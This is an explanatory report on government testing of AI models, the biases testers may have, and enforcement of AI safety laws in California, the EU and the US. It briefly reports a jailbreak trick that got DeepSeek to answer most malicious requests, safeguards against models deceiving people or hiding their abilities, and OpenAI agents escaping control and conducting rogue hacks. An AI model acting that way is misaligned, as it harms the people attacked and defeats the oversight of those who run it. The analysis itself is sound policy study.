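CAISI has repeatedly tested American and Chinese models using the same method. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every performance test. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick said the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He was using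 the results to advertise an industry that his department promotes, but the scores could still be accurate.

The choice of tests is a better reason for doubt. One test counted how often a model repeated misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party, and DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. Every model faced the same test, but that doesn't make a comparison fair if the tester picks subjects on which the foreign model is bound to do badly. This test covered only Chinese government propaganda, and a Chinese institute could probably get the opposite result by testing for American propaganda.

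CAISI took more precautions when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) reports that it committed to its set of tests in advance and used the settings that DeepSeek recommended. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Test | Who can see the questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
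|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests (average) | Anyone | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | Anyone | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | Anyone | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | A few outsiders | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench, translating programs | CAISI | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | CAISI's selection from a public platform | 71 | 46 | 32 |

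DeepSeek's model roughly matched Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but was far behind on the last three tests. In DeepSeek's own report, the model appeared about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek may have reported the tests on which its model did well, as American developers do, or some of the public questions may have been in the model's training data.

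Alternatively, CAISI may have built tests that suit American models, since it built PortBench and the hacking test itself. But DeepSeek also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize wrote.

CAISI's overall estimate also depends on how it weights the tests. It weights five fields equally, so the one hacking test counts as much as the three mathematics contests combined. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on that hacking test from only a sample of the tasks. Counting each test equally would probably have narrowed the gap. On CAISI's scale, if DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about three times in four and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten.

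One result favored DeepSeek. Its model was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. In September 2025, CAISI had found a comparable American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best. A tester that only wanted to embarrass Chinese companies would have had good reason to omit the newer result.

Private estimates provide a rough check on CAISI's eight-month estimate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. In September, Mozilla put models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, three to six months behind the best models. Both estimates are smaller than CAISI's, but they cover other models and later dates. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that various evaluations have consistently put Chinese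 models behind over the past year. The gap is therefore real, though politics may have made it look somewhat larger in CAISI's estimate.

These results don't show whether CAISI is lenient toward American models. CAISI compared DeepSeek's published claims with its own results, but didn't report the same comparison for OpenAI or Anthropic. It also acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its method. Testing for favoritism would require checking whether CAISI's scores fall further below the developers' own for Chinese models than for American ones.

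### When a high score is bad news

In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The private firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world for general ability that month, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at hacking. In a test using 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading American models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. The government testers call these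 results preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

The result makes American industry look good, but it also means that American models could do more damage if misused. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while customers get the models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The test therefore measured skill, and buyers can't tell from it which product would be easier to misuse.

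The American models averaged 76.2% on the Chrome test and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, but the testers didn't name the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Readers could therefore see each Chinese model's results but not those of each leading American model. The American developers may have lent their models without safeguards on condition of anonymity.

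AISI's involvement makes a purely American bias less likely, though Britain is a close US ally. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 465* (2026) that AISI has also compared downloadable Chinese models with the best closed models and found that the gap in hacking ability had shrunk in 2026. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 the same way once Moonshot released it for download.

### Officials who want a strong rival

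A tester with political motives might sometimes want Chinese models to score well. Lutnick wanted to show that American AI was winning, but officials who want money for American models, or who oppose slowing development, benefit when Chinese models seem close behind. The House Homeland Security Committee describes Chinese models as near the frontier, though it attributes much of their apparent progress to copying American ones. Trump has cited competition with China when rejecting calls for a slowdown, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Qian argues that many Americans still believe China is catching up, whatever the tests show.

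The direction of any political bias therefore depends on which officials control the tester, and control of CAISI has been changing. In April 2026 the White House asked the center's head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days after he started. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His old job did give him a possible conflict of interest, but if he lost the post because of the feud, his successors will have learned to avoid angering the White House.

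In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government implemented a new executive order on AI testing, though CAISI kept testing models internally. The Kimi K3 results still came out in July, so the halt didn't cover everything. If officials let CAISI publish results about Chinese models but not American ones, the public would get a one-sided picture even if every score were accurate. One report isn't enough to show that officials are doing this, especially since AISI might have published the results alone.

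OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, urged the administration to preserve the center and give it more resources. OpenAI may have valued skilled testing, or it may have preferred familiar testers to security officials who might delay its releases.

By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent head. It had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

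A White House official explained the move by saying that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law would make the center harder to abolish but would not necessarily give it more freedom to publish.

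### Governments as customers and shareholders

Governments also buy AI models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. NIST says CAISI will help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that the federal government is considering buying. A buyer has good reason to want honest tests, because it suffers if the product fails. This reason weakens once an agency depends on a model that would be expensive to replace.

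A government that owns shares in AI companies has a more direct conflict of interest. In June 2026, news reports said that senior American officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about giving the government shares. OpenAI's Sam Altman had first suggested the idea to Trump in 2025, according to Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. By July, OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake, which might go into a public investment fund. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* notes that OpenAI had delayed a model's wider launch a month earlier at the administration's request. Asked later about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might", though Anthropic had not been discussing one.

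At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If a bad test result lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the government would lose $625 million, more than 60 times what it spends on its testing center in a year. This stake corresponds to the assessor's share in the client's gain in the earlier model of the assessor's choice, except that the loss would fall on the government that funds the testers.

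Critics warn that if the US government took a stake in OpenAI, it would be both shareholder and regulator (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). The government already owns nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel but has no seats on its board. This limits the government's power over Intel but not its interest in the share price. The credit rating agency Moody's seems to have favored its owners' other investments without any known instruction from them.

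A stake in one developer could also make the government harsher toward another. In June the administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to withdraw foreigners' access to its most advanced models. It lifted the order after Anthropic assured it that immediate fixes had been made. There is no sign that the administration did this to help a competitor, but people would have had reason to wonder if the government had owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic. A fund that owned the same percentage of every American developer would have no reason to prefer one of them, but it would still profit when American models beat foreign ones.

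## Laws that rely on developers' own assessments, and how they are enforced

Under most new AI laws, each developer writes its own safety plan, runs its own tests and reports the results, and a public authority can punish developers that lie or break their own rules. Some laws add an outside auditor, whom the developer usually hires. How well this works depends on what authorities do when a developer seems to have broken its commitments, and most authorities have had less than a year to show how they will respond.

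### Publish a plan and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will prevent incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They must follow the framework and may not mislead the public about whether they have, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

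SB 53 leaves the content of the framework almost entirely to the developer. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A developer that promises little can comply easily. Gallagher reports that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, which defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, so the company could drop its promise to pause without changing the document it had written for California.

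Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, sees this freedom as a possible strength because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that officials probably shouldn't write technical rules, but doesn't think developers should write them either. In American accounting, a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

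The penalty is also small. A $1 million fine is less than one ten-thousandth of 1% of OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it adds almost nothing to L, the cost of getting caught, in the earlier inequality. A finding against the company could still cost it more than the fine by encouraging lawsuits or worrying customers.

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law was due to take effect in January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

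### Europe's code and its exceptions

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Following a voluntary code of practice is a recognised way to show compliance. Developers that sign it promise to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock et al.).

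The code has two exceptions to this duty. A developer needs no outside evaluator if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. It is also excused if it searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Both exceptions initially depend on the developer's judgment. To use the first, it must conclude that its new model is no more dangerous than an old one, which is the kind of conclusion an outside evaluator is meant to check. Where the duty applies, the developer still chooses the evaluator.

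The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model or order its recall in extreme cases. Access to the model matters most here because it would let the AI Office backcheck the developer's work.

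### Auditors whom the developer hires

Illinois enacted the strictest American auditing requirement, SB 315, in July 2026. From 2028, large frontier developers must "annually retain a third party" to audit them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer. But the developer still hires the auditor, so even an auditor who owns no shares in the developer can lose the next contract, as Gujarat's auditors could.

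The audit also covers compliance with the law's own requirements, including the requirement to publish a framework that the developer writes. An auditor may therefore find that a developer has fully followed a weak framework. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework was designed to be easy to comply with.

In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to use one. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organizations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Both laws could help buyers and insurers find competent testers, but a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to hire one.

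Connecticut instead offers companies a legal benefit for having their AI systems verified. Under a pilot program enacted in May, the state can approve up to five verification organizations to assess AI systems against standards that the state sets. A company that passes gets "evidentiary support" if someone sues it. This also gives companies a reason to try several organizations until one passes them, which Connecticut could prevent by making them disclose failed attempts.

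| Law | What the developer must do | Who checks | Does the developer choose the outside assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; signatories also use outside evaluators, with two exceptions | EU AI Office | Yes, but the AI Office can also test the model |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Attorney general | The law requires no outside assessor |
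| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it | State authorities | The law requires no outside assessor |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework and get a yearly audit from 2028 | A hired auditor | Yes |
| California SB 813 | Nothing; verification is voluntary | State-designated organizations | Yes |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing; auditors must register | The state keeps the register | Yes |
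| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nothing; verification is voluntary | Up to five state-approved organizations | Only from the state's list |

### Federal bills, an order and an accord

Congress has several proposals before it. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by verification organizations licensed by the Commerce Department, which also promotes AI exports. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would give most of the licensing to CAISI, the department's testing center.

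The discussion draft would also protect verifiers from lawsuits unless they committed willful misconduct. This immunity would encourage small organizations to enter the field, since one large claim could bankrupt them, but it would also lower L for the assessor. If Bazerman and his colleagues are right that most biased auditors don't realise they are biased, the immunity would cover most lenient reports. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

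*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Fines for a year-long violation could reach about $91 million. A daily fine also gives a developer much more reason to fix a problem quickly than California's cap on each violation does.

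Anthropic has proposed its own draft bill. Kalkar and colleagues report that the bill would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Evaluators can rarely reach such a definite finding, as Anthropic had found with its own biology tests.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't tell what officials ask for or what they do with bad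 results.

The companies' White House accord in September is also voluntary. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a "statement of principles" under which the companies will maintain "robust internal controls". The accord is nonbinding (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), so nobody can fine a company just for breaking it. But if a company publicly promised controls it didn't have, a regulator might argue that it deceived its customers.

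### How to recognize forbearance

An authority that takes no action against a developer may be unable to act, rather than choosing not to. Each reason it might be unable to act should leave different evidence.

- *Lack of power.* No law covers the conduct, or the available penalty is too small to justify a case. Officials who want to act will look for another law or ask for a new one.
- *Lack of staff.* The authority deals with the worst cases and ignores lesser ones, whichever company is involved.
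- *Lack of evidence.* Officials ask for information and the developer doesn't provide it, or they have no practical way to check what it provides.
- *A new law.* Officials have had little time, and investigations may be under way in secret. Public action should increase over the following months.

Forbearance is the best explanation when the authority had the power, the evidence and enough time to act, but did nothing. This explanation is stronger if the authority punished another company for the same thing. Forbearance and incapacity can also overlap. A legislature that wants an industry left alone can understaff its regulator, which will then seem merely incapable.

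### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the model without the safeguards required for that rating. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

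OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and read it as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording was not ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently, so OpenAI couldn't prove that the new one lacked this ability. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Gallagher notes that OpenAI said near the start of its safety report that it was "activating associated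 safeguards", but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December, ten months later, the state had announced no finding or penalty over the model.

The state's silence is weak evidence that it chose not to enforce the law. To win, it would have had to prove what OpenAI's wording meant and probably also how well the model could work alone. OpenAI held most of the evidence and had no reliable test itself. The state may have stayed silent because it lacked evidence and the law is new, which explains the silence at least as well. The case does show how a developer's self-assessment can determine its legal duty. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it after critics objected, and relied on its own experts'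 judgment to conclude that the rule didn't apply.

### Risk tiers that OpenAI didn't publish

The Midas Project's second complaint would be much easier to prove. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assess every new model on four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI would place the model in one of three tiers, and the tier would determine the safeguards the model needs.

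Forlini found no such tiers in the system cards for the next three major releases (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra). OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework, under which it had tested these models, the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. However, the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so those tests can't fill that gap.

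OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, and its lawyers could argue that it never promised to publish them. The attorney general could settle that by asking for the records. If this is a violation, it is the kind that a regulator "could easily establish", because officials wouldn't need to test a model or resolve a scientific dispute. Twelve tiers are missing, four for each of three releases. If a court treated each missing tier as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $12 million.

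California had announced no penalty over the missing tiers by early December, less than three months after Forlini reported the complaint. That is too soon to conclude that the state has decided not to act, especially as it was preparing a larger case against the same company. If another year passes without an explanation, the law's newness will no longer be a good excuse.

### California turns to older laws

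SB 53 also requires developers to report certain safety incidents to the state. But the state said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the threshold, according to Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The state therefore lacked the power to act, at least under that law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

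Attorney General Rob Bonta then announced a formal investigation, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, and sued the company on November 16. The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair competition includes unlawful business practices, so Bonta may still be able to use violations of other laws in the case.

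California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

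If the state is right about the subpoenas, it lacked evidence that only the developer could supply. Employees could have helped, but lawmakers narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing it, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging its staff from speaking up about safety.

The lawsuit is fairly strong evidence against capture in California, because the state depends heavily on the industry. AI brought it $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Stigler would have expected officials to protect such an industry. But the attack was famous by November, so the public was more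 likely to support a lawsuit and to criticize Bonta for doing nothing. Acting on the missing risk tiers offered no such political reward, so his willingness to sue over the attack doesn't guarantee that he will act on the tiers.

The penalties may be modest. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if a court counted violations by the number of customers misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models, either of which could matter more than the fines.

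Other states have also relied on general laws. In August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about possible violations of consumer protection and privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve its records and to stop prompting models to attempt advanced attacks in internal tests until it could do so safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). If OpenAI had stopped these tests for long, it might not have discovered how dangerous its models were. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless third parties oversee it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

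Private groups can sue even if a regulator prefers to wait. On November 12, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites several incidents involving Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's.

California is also trying to strengthen its rules. On November 18 it recommended new safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). In August, OpenAI had asked the state to toughen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California was already using its older laws, so it seems unlikely that officials were asking for more power to cover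 for a failure to use what they had.

### The EU AI Office asks questions

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It made its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. In the other set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models in use, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

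The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. It had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests are some evidence that the office is not holding back from enforcement.

By early December, the AI Office had announced no fine or model evaluation of its own, though four months is a short time for a case of this size. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents, so the Office's power over them is uncertain. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, whereas OpenAI was testing internally and one of its models was unreleased. EUbusiness notes that models on the market before August 2025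 also have until August 2027 to comply.

Staffing may become a more serious problem. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what developers tell it. Until those are ready, it won't be able to make full use of its right to test models.

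The EU also limits who can bring it evidence. Its public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, and only companies that build products on someone else's model can formally complain about breaches of those duties, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A watchdog like the Midas Project therefore couldn't use either channel for a complaint like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. Employees and contractors can report through an anonymous inbox, which lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report.

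The Commission doesn't seem generally afraid of large American companies, since it fined Google €890 million in July under another digital law. The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest, but legislators made that decision, so the AI Office wasn't overlooking violations. The delay would still be a case of regulatory capture if industry lobbying caused it.

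### Severity from Washington

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no AI-specific safety law to enforce, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began over the summer. The subpoenas reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC is still gathering evidence, so the absence of penalties so far is not a good guide to its willingness to impose them.

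The administration has also restrained developers without using a law. Before the June executive order, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, partly because of its hacking ability. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block the model. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that risked damaging an already poor relationship. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

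On June 12 the Commerce Department went further and used export controls, which are legally binding. Its order on foreigners' access forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Losing them for almost three weeks probably cost Anthropic far more than a $1 million fine would have. A simple theory of regulatory capture doesn't easily explain why a department that promotes American AI would act against one of the country's leading developers. The order also shows that the federal government can stop a model quickly without an AI safety law, at least when it can present the danger as a matter of national security.

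But a government that is strict with one company can still be lenient with another. That month the administration, which was feuding with Anthropic, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 instead of ordering it to. The models may have posed different risks, or Anthropic's may have had a more urgent flaw. Officials haven't published the evidence they had on each model, so outsiders can't judge whether they were even-handed. Even with Anthropic, they relied partly on the company's word when they lifted the order.
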